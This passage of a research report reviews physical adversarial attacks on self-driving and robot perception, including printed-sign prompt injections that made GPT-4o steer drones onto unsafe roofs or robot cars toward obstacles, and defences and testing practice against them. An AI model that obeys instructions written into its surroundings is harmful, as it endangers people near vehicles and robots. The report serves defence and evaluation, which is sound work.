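A vehicle travelling at 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second) and braking at 6 metres per second squared stops in 15 metres. Under one of the attacks, the YOLOv3 detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, and the tracker kept track of the sign through the frames the detector missed.

The 71.2% is also misleading because it averages nine distance ranges, including five beyond 20 metres where the detector, YOLOv2, could not find the clean sign either. Those five ranges count as almost complete successes for the attack. Within 20 metres, the detector missed the attacked sign about 35% of the time and the clean sign about 24% of the time.

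Wang and colleagues next redesigned the attacks to take the car into account. Earlier attackers had trained their patterns on small and large images of the sign equally often, but a car approaching at constant speed records many more frames in which the sign is small. The number of frames at size $s$ is proportional to $1/s^2$, so the sign takes as long to grow from 20 to 40 pixels as the car then takes to reach it. The new attacks followed this distribution and concentrated on the distances at which the car could still stop in time if it detected the sign.

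The redesigned attacks made the car run the stop sign in 10% to 100% of trials, depending on the speed and the detector, and in 72% on average. Testing the detector alone can understate an attack's effect on the car. Redesigning one attack raised its success rate against YOLOv5 alone only from 41.0% to 62.3%, but at 35 miles per hour it raised the share of trials in which the car ran the sign from 0% to 100%.

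The simulation may still understate how well hiding attacks work, because it removed each detection independently. Real misses probably come in runs, for example while a reflection covers part of the sign, and a tracker drops an object only after several misses in a row. If each frame has an independent 80% chance of a miss, the chance of missing six given frames in a row is only 26%. If the same condition affects all six, the chance could be close to 80%.

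The reassuring result for stop signs did not extend to people. An existing T-shirt pattern caused collisions with a pedestrian in 47% of runs on average, and a redesigned one in 82%. The researchers added these patterns to video digitally, so they might be less effective when printed.

### Commercial cars and their memory of signs

Tests on real cars have also given mixed results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial car's perception system in real driving. In the test of four commercial car models described at the start of this report, most combinations of sign, attack, substitute network and car had no effect.

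In that test, Wang and colleagues put up altered stop signs and 25-mile-per-hour signs on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, and drove each car towards them from about 50 metres away. They tried three attacks, each made on two different substitute networks, with three runs per combination. The only successes were against the stop-sign function of one car. Results on research networks were a poor guide to which attack would work on a car. An attack that had fooled other research networks 89.8% of the time fooled none of the cars, while one with a rate of 18.9% reliably fooled one of them.

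To study the cars' memory, the researchers parked each one, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars responded in every trial as if the sign were still there. An ordinary tracker would have discarded the sign within about three seconds.

This kind of memory changes how the success rate should be calculated. Suppose the approach consists of $m$ periods, each just long enough for the car to register a sign, and the attack succeeds in period $j$ with probability $q_j$. If the periods are independent,

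$$P(\text{sign stays hidden})=\prod_{j=1}^{m}q_j,\qquad P(\text{false sign appears})=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-q_j).$$

With five periods and a 50% chance in each, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and an appearing attack 97% of the time. When Wang and colleagues applied this calculation to attacks they had printed and filmed outdoors, the average success rate of hiding attacks on unfamiliar networks fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. For two attacks from a single earlier paper, the rates were 12.4% for the hiding attack and 64.2% for the appearing attack.

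The calculation probably goes too far for hiding attacks, because the periods are unlikely to be independent. A network that is vulnerable to a particular pattern may stay vulnerable for the whole approach. The results on the cars fit this, since every combination succeeded in either all three runs or none. Memory also can't fully explain the failures, because the car without it resisted every attack and the car that Wang and colleagues fooled has it.

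The low speed may also have helped the cars register the sign. The researchers drove at 5 miles per hour for safety, so covering 50 metres took about 22 seconds. At 30 miles per hour it would take less than 4 seconds, and a car would have far fewer chances to register the sign.

### Protection that nobody designed as a defence

Manufacturers have good reasons, unrelated to attackers, to include features that can also stop a hiding attack. A car needs to store a speed limit, for example, because the limit still applies after the car has passed the sign. Trackers bridge gaps in detection because detectors miss things even when nobody is attacking them. Good brakes let a car detect a hazard later and still stop in time.

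Such protection is a weak basis for a security claim, partly because an engineer may change the settings it depends on for other reasons, such as passengers' comfort. In the simulator, Wang and colleagues tested one of the original attacks at 35 miles per hour with a tracker that forgets an object after five missed frames. The car never ran the sign when it braked at 6 metres per second squared, but it did so in half of the trials when it braked at 3.4. The gentler braking lengthens the stopping distance from about 20 metres to about 36, and the detector almost never found the attacked sign from more than 36 metres away.

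An attacker can also design around these features. Averaged over six combinations of braking and tracker settings, the original attack caused violations in 18% of runs and the redesigned attack in 98%. The test on commercial cars did not include the redesigned attack, because Wang and colleagues chose attacks that had already worked, when printed, on networks they were not designed for. The low overall success rate in that test is therefore a static result. Attacks designed for the cars' memory might do better, although the attackers would still lack access to the cars' networks.

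Features that hinder one attack can help another. If a car remembers the signs it detects, an attack that hides a real sign has to work throughout the approach, but an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once. A defence added to such a car therefore has to restore a hidden sign only once, but has to block a false sign every time. In the drone tests described earlier, the system's own reaction brought the drone closer to the attacker.

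### What a small number of runs can show

Physical tests take so long that most include only a few runs. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car to test 14 signs three times each. They estimated that testing each sign 30 times would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change completely.

If an attack has a true success rate of $p$, the chance that it fails in all of $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

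$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If an attack fails in all 20 runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 14%, because an attack that works 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 20 times in a row ($0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$).

| Runs, all of them failures | 95% upper limit on the attack's success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

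For each combination that failed three times on a commercial car, the true success rate could therefore be as high as 63%. Three successes in three runs show only that the rate is probably above 37%. Wang and colleagues write that they could not calculate statistical significance for single combinations because the results did not vary, and that a few more runs would be unlikely to change them. But these limits can be calculated without any variation, and they show that three runs alone establish little. The overall success rate of 6.67% uses all 90 runs, but it is an average across different cars and attacks, so it does not give the rate for any one of them.

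Small trials are also poor at comparing defences. Suppose an attack gets past one defence in 0 of 10 runs and past another in 3 of 10. Even if the two defences were equally good, all three successes would be against the second about one time in ten.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Twenty frames from one video share the same print, light and route, so they are closer to one run than to 20. Even 20 separate drives past the same print on one afternoon mainly show whether the result repeats under those conditions. To support a claim about other conditions, testers need new prints, places and days. The limit also applies only to the attack they tried, not to a redesigned pattern.

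## Can systems that read signs and follow language be protected?

The classifiers and detectors described so far choose from a fixed list of labels. Many research systems for cars, drones and robots now use a vision-language model instead, which takes pictures and written text together and answers in text. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write its answer as

$$y=f_l\big(f_v(I),\,f_t(p)\big),$$

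where $f_v$ turns the picture $I$ into numbers, $f_t$ does the same for the operator's written prompt $p$, and the language model $f_l$ composes an answer from both. The operator might ask which of two roofs is safer to land on, and ordinary control software then carries out the answer.

Words on a poster reach the system as part of an image, but they can affect its answer much as the operator's own words do. A sign can therefore act as an instruction, which makes it a physical form of prompt injection.

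Such a sign has very little of the texture that a texture-based patch finder detects. Jedi looks for high entropy, but a sign in two flat colours has at most 1 bit out of a possible 8, apart from shading and camera noise. A filter for sharp edges would react just as strongly to the lettering on a real road sign. The sign is an attack because of its wording and who put it there, and a patch finder can't determine either from texture.

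### The CHAI experiments

Burbano and colleagues assume an attacker who can't touch the vehicle or its software but knows the system's prompt and can test signs on the same model beforehand. *CHAI* first has a second language model propose short commands, test them on pictures and use the results to propose better ones. A random search then picks the command and the colours of the letters and background, sampling increasingly from the combinations that worked. The same sign has to work on a set of pictures. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a later attack that doesn't require knowing the user's question.

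The researchers attacked GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5, both from 2024, in three tasks with still pictures. A drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one, a tracking drone had to find a police car, and DriveLM, a research driving system, had to choose an action from six camera views. The drone pictures came from a simulator and the driving pictures from real streets, but the signs were all added digitally. For a fourth task, the researchers printed signs and put them in front of a small robot car whose path was blocked.

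The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. The first three rows are for pictures that were not used to design the sign.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.38% | 21.88% | 52.22% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91.00% | 15.00% | 66.50% |
| DriveLM | 2.08% | 81.92% | 33.08% | 51.25% |
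| Robot car, printed sign on the obstacle | 4.28% | 87.76% | 17.40% | 54.29% |
| Robot car, printed sign to the side | 4.28% | 92.50% | 17.40% | 42.14% |

On the pictures used to design the signs, GPT-4o's rates were 72.75% for drone landing and 81.78% for DriveLM. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* rounds the DriveLM figure to 81.8% but gives 68.1% for drone landing, which doesn't match the paper's tables.

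None of these figures comes from a full-sized vehicle. Even with the robot car, the researchers scored the model's commands on photographs from the car's camera, so the 87.76% is the rate of orders to proceed, not of collisions. The one closed-loop test, in which the model's answer changed what the drone did next, took place in a flight simulator. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. When a debris-covered roof had a sign reading "Safe to land", the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

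GPT-4o's explanations show why better perception alone wouldn't solve the problem. In the robot test, its output identified both the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but gave the sign "PROCEED ONWARD" as a reason that moving forward was safe. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so a filter for English commands would be easy to avoid.

An ordinary adversarial patch did much worse in the landing task, although the researchers tried it on a different model, LLaVA. It succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the picture, and 40% of the time when it covered 64%.

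Burbano and colleagues did not test any defences, but they suggest filtering text in the picture or commands in the output, training the model to resist such signs, and adapting the proofs developed for patches. They doubt that a system could just require proof of who wrote an instruction, because nobody can list in advance everyone who has a right to give instructions on a public street. Turning off reading would also make a car ignore a road worker's sign. They think the system has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and task.

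### Making an image model ignore words

Most of the measured defences protect CLIP, a network that matches pictures with written descriptions and supplies the image-processing part of many vision-language models. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with descriptions such as "a photo of a cat". Words written in the picture can outweigh the object it shows, and researchers call this a typographic attack. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) gives the example of a cat labelled "Goose" that the model classifies as a goose.

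Azuma and Matsui (2023) proposed an early defence in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*. They left CLIP unchanged and trained one artificial word to put before the class name in each description, so that the description matches the object better than it matches the written label. This helps only where the system compares pictures with descriptions that the defender controls.

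Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, changed the image side instead. CLIP's image network contains hundreds of attention heads, small components that each decide which parts of the picture to draw information from. The researchers added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and scored each head $h$ by

$$T_h=\sum_{x}\frac{\text{attention of } h \text{ to the text region of } x}{\text{attention of } h \text{ to the whole of } x}.$$

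The method tested heads in order of score, from highest to lowest, and switched off each one whose removal improved accuracy on attacked pictures. It stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by a full point. This removed 4.5% to 10.1% of the heads, depending on model size.

Hufe and colleagues compared the two defences on one version of CLIP. The first three collections contain words on Post-it notes, and the last two contain no attacks.

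| Pictures | No defence | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 (1,000 attacks) | 54.40% | 62.20% | 71.00% |
| Disentangling (180 attacks) | 50.56% | 82.78% | 60.56% |
| PAINT (110 attacks) | 61.81% | 71.82% | 76.36% |
| Food | 90.48% | 89.83% | 89.31% |
| Aircraft | 36.36% | 32.94% | 34.62% |

Neither defence is clearly better. Across five sizes of CLIP, Dyslexify raised scores on the Post-it collections by 9 to 31 points but lowered them on a test of reading single words by 8 to 30 points. Hufe and colleagues advise against using the altered models where reading matters. They did not measure how Defense-Prefix affects reading.

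A much simpler method did better than Dyslexify in the Dyslexify paper's own tests. It runs a text detector over each picture and blurs whatever it finds. On ImageNet pictures with typed words added, the second-largest model scored 46.70% without a defence, 68.76% with Dyslexify and 79.56% with blurring. Blurring scored higher than Dyslexify at all five model sizes and hardly affected results on ordinary pictures. But the words were in three common typefaces, which are easy to detect, and the comparison did not include the handwritten notes.

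Dyslexify may not protect a robot's planner at all. It stops the selected attention heads from passing information about words to CLIP's summary of the whole picture. But models such as LLaVA also use CLIP's separate descriptions of each part of the picture, which the defence does not change.

All these results come from static attacks. An adaptive test doesn't need gradients, although Hufe and colleagues say one isn't feasible because typographic attacks provide none. *CHAI* found its signs by trial and error, without gradients, and an attacker could search in the same way for wording, lettering or placement that gets past Dyslexify. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), which also switches off a fixed set of heads, states its limits more openly. It describes its method as a static defence against static attacks, and lists handwriting,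 extreme warping and very faint text as plausible but untested ways around it.

### Filtering or judging the words

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested filters on a sorting robot that uses a vision-language model as its planner. They tried 20 attack texts, such as ones that redefined the task or claimed authority, in three physical layouts. A defensive prompt was 75% to 100% effective, depending on the model, and a two-stage check was 85% to 100% effective. Masking all text before the planner received the picture was 100% effective.

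The last result is unsurprising because a planner that never receives the words can't follow them, but it also can't read a label on a parcel. The abstract acknowledges that choosing a defence involves trade-offs, but it gives no figure for lost reading ability and mentions no attack redesigned to get past the defences. An attacker facing a text mask would look for lettering that the text detector misses and the planner can still read. If the filter also has to understand the words, the attacker can target that step too. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) cites attacks on text-recognition programs going back to 2018.

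*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) replaces suspicious words instead of hiding them. It finds the text most likely to affect the answer, makes two copies of the picture with different irrelevant words in its place, and checks whether the model gives the same answer to both. The paper reports a recovery rate of 67.9% to 75.0%, presumably the share of misled answers that the method corrects, and a harm rate of 0.5% to 1.1%. The abstract mentions no adaptive attack. The low harm rate may not carry over to driving, because the words most likely to affect a car's decision include those on genuine road signs. If *QuISE* replaced "Road closed" with two irrelevant phrases, both copies might lead to the same wrong answer.

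*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) presents a framework that comes closer to the judgement Burbano and colleagues ask for. It checks whether text is relevant and fits the rest of the scene. In an edited street picture, an unprotected model turned right because of an advertisement, while the framework ignored it and drove on. In a landing task, the framework rejected a misleading sign because people were visible on the roof. The unprotected model also ignored a genuine "Road Closed" sign when instructed to drive forward, so a useful defence has to prevent a model from ignoring genuine signs as well as from following misleading ones. These individual cases don't establish how often the framework works.

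### Patches against robot models

Vision-language-action models turn pictures and a spoken or written command directly into movements of a robot arm. Ordinary adversarial patches work well on them. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack called UADA that made every task fail in some simulations and succeeded in over 43% of physical trials. Defences that find patches by their texture may struggle too, since *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses a diffusion model to make natural-looking patches that steer a robot towards an action the attacker has chosen.

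One defence trains the model on patches. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, developed a patch that pushes the model's internal description of the scene away from its normal value. They then retrained the model's image-processing part so that clean and attacked pictures produce similar descriptions. They report that this reduces the damage in simulation, but their abstract gives no figures and doesn't mention testing the retrained model against a new attack.

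RECLAIM filters the robot model's input without retraining the model. It looks for regions where the model's attention stays for a long time, and discounts those where the arm and gripper are known to be. It then tries nine edits on each suspicious region, such as grey filling, blurring and inpainting. It favours edits that draw attention away from the region and increase the model's confidence in its next movement. It keeps the chosen edit for up to 20 steps before comparing edits again.

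In 240 simulated runs with the OpenVLA model, the UADA attack reduced task success from 68.75% to 0%. RECLAIM restored it to 52.92%, and PAD to 40.83%. On a second model, NORA, the gain was only about three points, from 37.08% to 40.12%.

The filter made long tasks less likely to succeed. With no patch in view, the success rate fell from 50% to 30%, though that is a difference of only four runs in 20. Tests with a plain grey square, which is not an attack, gave stronger evidence. OpenVLA completed 32 of 60 long tasks without the filter and 17 with it. Each full comparison of edits took almost six seconds, which could be a problem for a moving robot.

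Zhu and colleagues used patches made in advance and reported no adaptive test. An attacker could try a patch that spreads the model's attention over a wide area, or one placed beside the gripper, where RECLAIM discounts attention.

Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, adapt PatchCleanser's double masking. Two masked pictures rarely produce exactly the same movement, so the program has to allow some difference. It accepts the action $A_i$, computed under mask $i$, only if

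$$d(A_{ij},A_i)\le\tau\,Q_{ij}\quad\text{for every second mask }j,$$

leaving out a tiny constant. Here $A_{ij}$ is the action under both masks, $d$ measures the difference, $Q_{ij}$ is the largest difference normally expected for that pair, and $\tau$ is a tolerance set on unattacked runs. One of the second masks must cover any patch of up to the stated size, so an accepted action is always close to one that the patch could not have influenced. This guarantees task success only if actions that close to the clean ones are good enough to complete the task.

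With the defence, the four robot models completed between 83.5% and 94% of tasks in simulation under patch attack. The share of runs that both succeeded and passed the check at every decision ranged from 61.75% to 94%. These "certified" rates come from runs under particular attacks, so they are not lower bounds like PatchCleanser's certified accuracy. A different patch could make the check fail, and the robot would then use an action without a guarantee. It is also unclear why 94% of one model's attacked runs passed the check, since Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ so that roughly half of normal runs should fail it.

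On a real robot arm, the model succeeded in 9 of 10 trials without a patch, 4 of 10 with a patch, and 6 of 10 with both the patch and the defence. Three of those six successes were certified. Two extra successes in ten trials could easily be chance.

The proof would also cover a small readable sign, although Lu and colleagues tested only patches and textures. But masking creates a conflict for a system that is supposed to obey signs, because a decision that stays the same whichever small region is hidden can't depend on a single stop sign.

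## How should a defence be tested before its strength is believed?

Most defences for sign-reading systems and robots have been tested only against static attacks, as many patch defences were before stronger tests showed they were weak. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the 2019 checklist by Carlini and eight others, explains how to avoid this. Its advice, with some additions for cameras and printed objects, gives an eight-step plan. The quick steps come early because they can rule out a defence before anyone spends weeks attacking it.

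### A claim that a test could refute

The designers first state their threat model. Without one, a claim such as "robust to physical attacks" is hard to test, because the designers can dismiss any successful attack as something they never meant to cover. Taken literally, the claim is also false, since an attacker can put a bag over the camera. The checklist calls for a claim that an experiment could contradict, and an attack must fall within the stated threat model to contradict it. A 60-centimetre patch that beats a defence designed for 40-centimetre patches is a useful finding, but it doesn't refute the designers' claim.

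The checklist sets two conditions for anything that a threat model keeps secret from the attacker. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to work it out. A new random choice for each frame meets both. A hidden alarm threshold fails the second, because anyone who buys the camera can show it a series of patches and work out the threshold.

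### Clean pictures and delay

The second step is to measure the defence's performance on unattacked images and its processing time per image. The unattacked images should include posters, safety vests and printed T-shirts, since many of the defence's mistakes would not show up without them. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, the fastest removal defence took 44 milliseconds per image. A camera running at 30 frames a second produces an image every 33 milliseconds, so even this defence would have to skip frames on the same hardware.

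*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy of attacks and defences (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), recommends judging all such measures together. One defence is clearly better than another only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. In the static benchmark, NutNet beat DIFFender on clean pictures, patched pictures and speed. Neither NutNet nor SAC was clearly better than the other, because SAC was faster and did less harm to clean pictures but protected less well.

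### Static attacks, then people who want the defence to fail

The third test uses static attacks to check whether the patches damage the undefended system and whether the defence has any effect. A defence that fails this test needs no further testing, but one that passes has only met a baseline.

The fourth step is an adaptive attack by people who are trying to make the defence fail. A failed attack is evidence of a strong defence only if the attack itself was strong. Besides the symptoms of obfuscated gradients described earlier, the checklist includes several ways to check the attack's strength.

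- Double the number of optimisation steps. If the attack then succeeds more often, the search had not finished. Few real attackers could afford 100 steps but not 1,000.
- Start the search from several random patterns. Earlier researchers found at least ten starting points effective.
- If the defence makes random choices, fix them and attack again. An attack that still fails is probably faulty. Then restore the randomness gradually and check that the success rate starts to fall.
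- Try any new attack on a defence already known to be weak.
- Remove the protective part and attack what remains. If the attack still fails, something other than the defence is blocking it.

Feng and colleagues' search usually beat a single fixed canary, so their test of the randomised canary passes the first half of the randomness check. They reported no results for settings between one canary and six combinations. Those results could have shown whether success fell gradually or the search broke down.

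The attacks also need to differ from one another. Testing with two nearly identical gradient attacks reveals little more than testing with one, and an attack that the designers used in training should never be the only test.

In the fifth step, testers report the worst result for each picture across all the attacks, as Athalye and colleagues recommended. According to the checklist, the strongest single attack often comes close to this combined result, so a wide gap suggests that none of the attacks was near the best possible. For printed patches, testers should also report the result for the single most effective pattern.

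### Unfamiliar patterns, real objects and open code

In the sixth step, testers test the defence against patterns unlike those used to develop it. Ideally, someone other than the designers makes these patterns and withholds them until the design is final, because designers who know the test patterns may unintentionally tune the defence to them.

The seventh step is to repeat the tests with physical objects, which researchers have often skipped. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes nine defences but reports tests on physical attacks for only two of them, one of which had nothing to do with surveillance. The survey calls for tests under different capture conditions, lighting and types of attack. Changing one condition at a time also helps. Wei and colleagues note that many attacks simulate changes of size, position, angle and brightness, although it is often unclear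 how much each contributes. Simulators can narrow down which conditions to try, but the number of physical runs still limits what the result can show.

Finally, the designers release the code and the trained network, because even careful tests can contain errors that only other people will find. The checklist reports that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long rebuilding the defences they examined in 2018 as attacking them. It recommends releasing the same network that produced the published results and a single command that runs the whole defence on one picture. A company that won't publish its code could still give outside testers full access under contract.

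### An invented defence goes through the plan

Fadeout is an invented defence, as are all its figures. It protects a camera that detects people at a warehouse gate. Fadeout blanks any region of the camera's picture that looks like a patch. Its designers advertise that the protected camera detects 92% of people who carry an adversarial patch. Steps 2 to 6 use 1,000 pictures with one person in each.

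| Step | Invented result | What the designers can honestly claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat model | One printed patch up to 40 cm square, 3 to 10 metres from the camera; the attacker knows the detector and Fadeout | Nothing yet, but a test could now prove them wrong |
| 2. Clean pictures and delay | 950 people found, compared with 970 without Fadeout; 32 milliseconds per picture in total | Fadeout keeps up with the camera and misses 2% more people |
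| 3. Static attacks | 920 found, compared with 300 without Fadeout | It works well against patches made for the undefended detector |
| 4. Adaptive attacks | 780 found under the designers' attack, 610 under the best outside attack | An informed attacker can hide about two people in five |
| 5. Worst result per picture | 520 found | At most 52% of people stay visible whatever the attack |
| 6. Unfamiliar patterns | 450 found with the best new pattern, 410 after combining all attacks | At most 41% stay visible |
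| 7. Printed patches | Walker detected in 30 of 60 walks, compared with 18 of 60 without Fadeout | Against the best print so far, Fadeout raises detection at this gate from 30% to about 50% |
| 8. Code released | With another group's print, 21 of 60 walks, compared with 17 without Fadeout | It helps against ready-made patches, but has no clear benefit against the best known attack |

The 920 in step 3 was never wrong. It answered a narrower question than the advertisement implied.

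In step 4, the designers stopped their attack after 100 iterations. The outside testers ran it for longer, and the number of people still detected was 700 after 200 iterations, 645 after 400 and 640 after 800, by which point it had levelled off. They lowered the count to 610 with a different attack, using a smooth patch that Fadeout rarely detected. The gap between 610 and the combined 520 suggested that a better pattern existed, and the patch resembling a company logo in step 6 was one.

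The percentages in steps 6 and 7 measure different things. A walk lasts hundreds of frames, and the testers counted the walker as detected if the camera reported him for one full second at any point, so missing half of the walks is a serious failure. The testers first tried three prints on 20 walks each, then repeated the most successful one on 60 new walks, because the worst result from three small samples is partly due to chance.

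### What an alarm costs

Suppose Fadeout also raises an alarm whenever it blanks something, and it wrongly blanks something in 1% of frames. At 30 frames a second, that is 1,080 false alarms an hour. If a guard needed only ten seconds to check each one, checking an hour's false alarms would take three hours.

The system therefore has to combine frames before it alerts anyone. It could alert the guard only if Fadeout reacts in at least ten of the 15 frames in a half-second block. This would remove nearly all false alerts if the errors were independent, but in video they seldom are, because a striped safety vest that looks like a patch in one frame will probably look like one in the next. If each such vest stays in view for six seconds, or 180 frames, the 1,080 false alarms come from six vests, and the guard would still have six false incidents an hour, or 144 a day.

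Combining frames also gives the attacker room. If Fadeout reacts to the patch in any one frame with probability $q$, and the frames are independent, the chance of an alert in one block is

$$P=\sum_{k=10}^{15}\binom{15}{k}q^{k}(1-q)^{15-k}.$$

For $q=0.8$ this is 94%, so an alert is almost certain during a ten-second walk. If the attacker redesigns the patch to lower $q$ to 0.3, the chance of an alert falls to 0.4% per block, or about 7% over the 20 blocks of the walk, even though Fadeout would still react to him nine times a second on average.

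A per-frame alarm rate hides both problems. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) similarly makes persistence over time one of the main questions by which it organises research on attacks, because a surveillance system rarely consists of a detector working on isolated frames. Testers should report false alerts per day of ordinary video and the share of attacked walks that cause an alert when the attacker knows the rule for combining frames.

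Both figures depend on the alarm threshold. For defences that reject suspicious inputs, the checklist recommends a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true alarm rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. A designer who reports only one point on the curve could have chosen the most flattering one. Raising an alarm is also no easier than giving the right answer. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that detecting adversarial inputs is as difficult as building a defence against them.

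### Who should do the testing?

Designers have to attack their own defence, because they know it best and can still change it. Vassilev and colleagues also recommend this, but observe that it is difficult and time-consuming, so the tests often lack rigour. Designers also have a conflict of interest, because after months of work on a defence they want attacks on it to fail, and few will look hard for the bug that made an attack fail.

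A defence still needs outside testing after the checklist has been completed. A later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) goes through the checklist's main points. Its entry on the threat model mostly lists things the defence doesn't have, such as a denoiser, and leaves out the attacker's goal and what the attacker may change. Its entry on adaptive attacks names two standard attacks and one designed for the model. The checklist includes a warning against following it mechanically and a note that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item.

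Outside tests are scarce. According to the 2019 checklist, there was about one paper re-testing earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones. A buyer can help by paying for the attack separately and giving the testers a reason to succeed, for example a bonus for each new way they find past the defence.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried to make such testing easier through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme. In 2021 the programme released shared tools, including Armory, a platform for running attacks and defences under the same conditions, along with the APRICOT photographs of printed patches. A common platform makes results easier to compare and saves testers from rebuilding everything. But each new defence needs its own attack, and in 2025 Vassilev and colleagues still listed the lack of reliable benchmarks as a general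 problem.

### What official rules require

NIST's guidance is voluntary and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept, whereas the European Union's AI Act is binding. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must, where appropriate, address threats that include inputs designed to make a model err. The article sets no minimum score and doesn't require testing with adaptive attacks, so much depends on the technical standards meant to supply the details.

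These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including biometrics, critical infrastructure and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

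The lawmakers delayed the duties partly because the standards were late, but the new dates will not move automatically if the standards are late again. A system on the market before the relevant date generally falls under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

Article 15 will also apply to fewer of the systems in the research than one might expect. Annex III covers face recognition that identifies people at a distance, but the Act leaves cars to vehicle-approval law. The Omnibus now treats machinery similarly. According to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, so an industrial robot's maker would comply with them under that law. For most Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own compliance, so the quality of its internal testing matters even more.

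### Is worst-case testing too strict?

Critics of worst-case testing can point out that real attackers seldom compute gradients. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, using methods such as masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. In a later case, US prosecutors said that a man used wigs to get past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

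A defence can also reduce accuracy when there is no attack. Suppose that one in 10,000 people at Fadeout's gate carries a ready-made patch. In a million pictures, Fadeout would detect 62 more of the 100 attackers but miss about 20,000 more ordinary visitors. It would be worth having only if missing an attacker were over 300 times as harmful as missing a visitor. That may well be true for a camera that guards a warehouse against burglars, but not for one that counts shoppers. This is consistent with the checklist, under which any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable if attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack do little harm.

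These are good reasons not to buy a defence, but they don't make a weak defence strong. A static result can help a buyer who expects only copied patches, as long as the seller labels it as static. The checklist is stricter and states that there is no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence. That seems too strict for a buyer deciding today, though it is sound advice for a claim that has to last.

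The wigs and masks are a reason to test defences against crude attacks as well as sophisticated ones. If a defence withstands an optimised patch but fails to detect a person behind an open umbrella, no gradient calculation would reveal that failure.

Worst-case testing is useful even when nobody is attacking the system. If a system fails once in a billion random situations, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but someone deliberately searching for it may find it. Vassilev and colleagues add that testing can close off many lines of attack, so that a successful attack takes more effort than most attackers will make. They also caution that testing can't guarantee safety, so an organisation may need further safeguards where the stakes are high.

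A tester who considers the worst case unrealistic can narrow the threat model, for example to attackers who can query a camera but cannot obtain its network. Readers can then see and dispute that assumption. If the tester instead keeps the broad claim and runs a weaker attack, readers cannot tell whether the attack failed because the defence is strong or because the search was poor.
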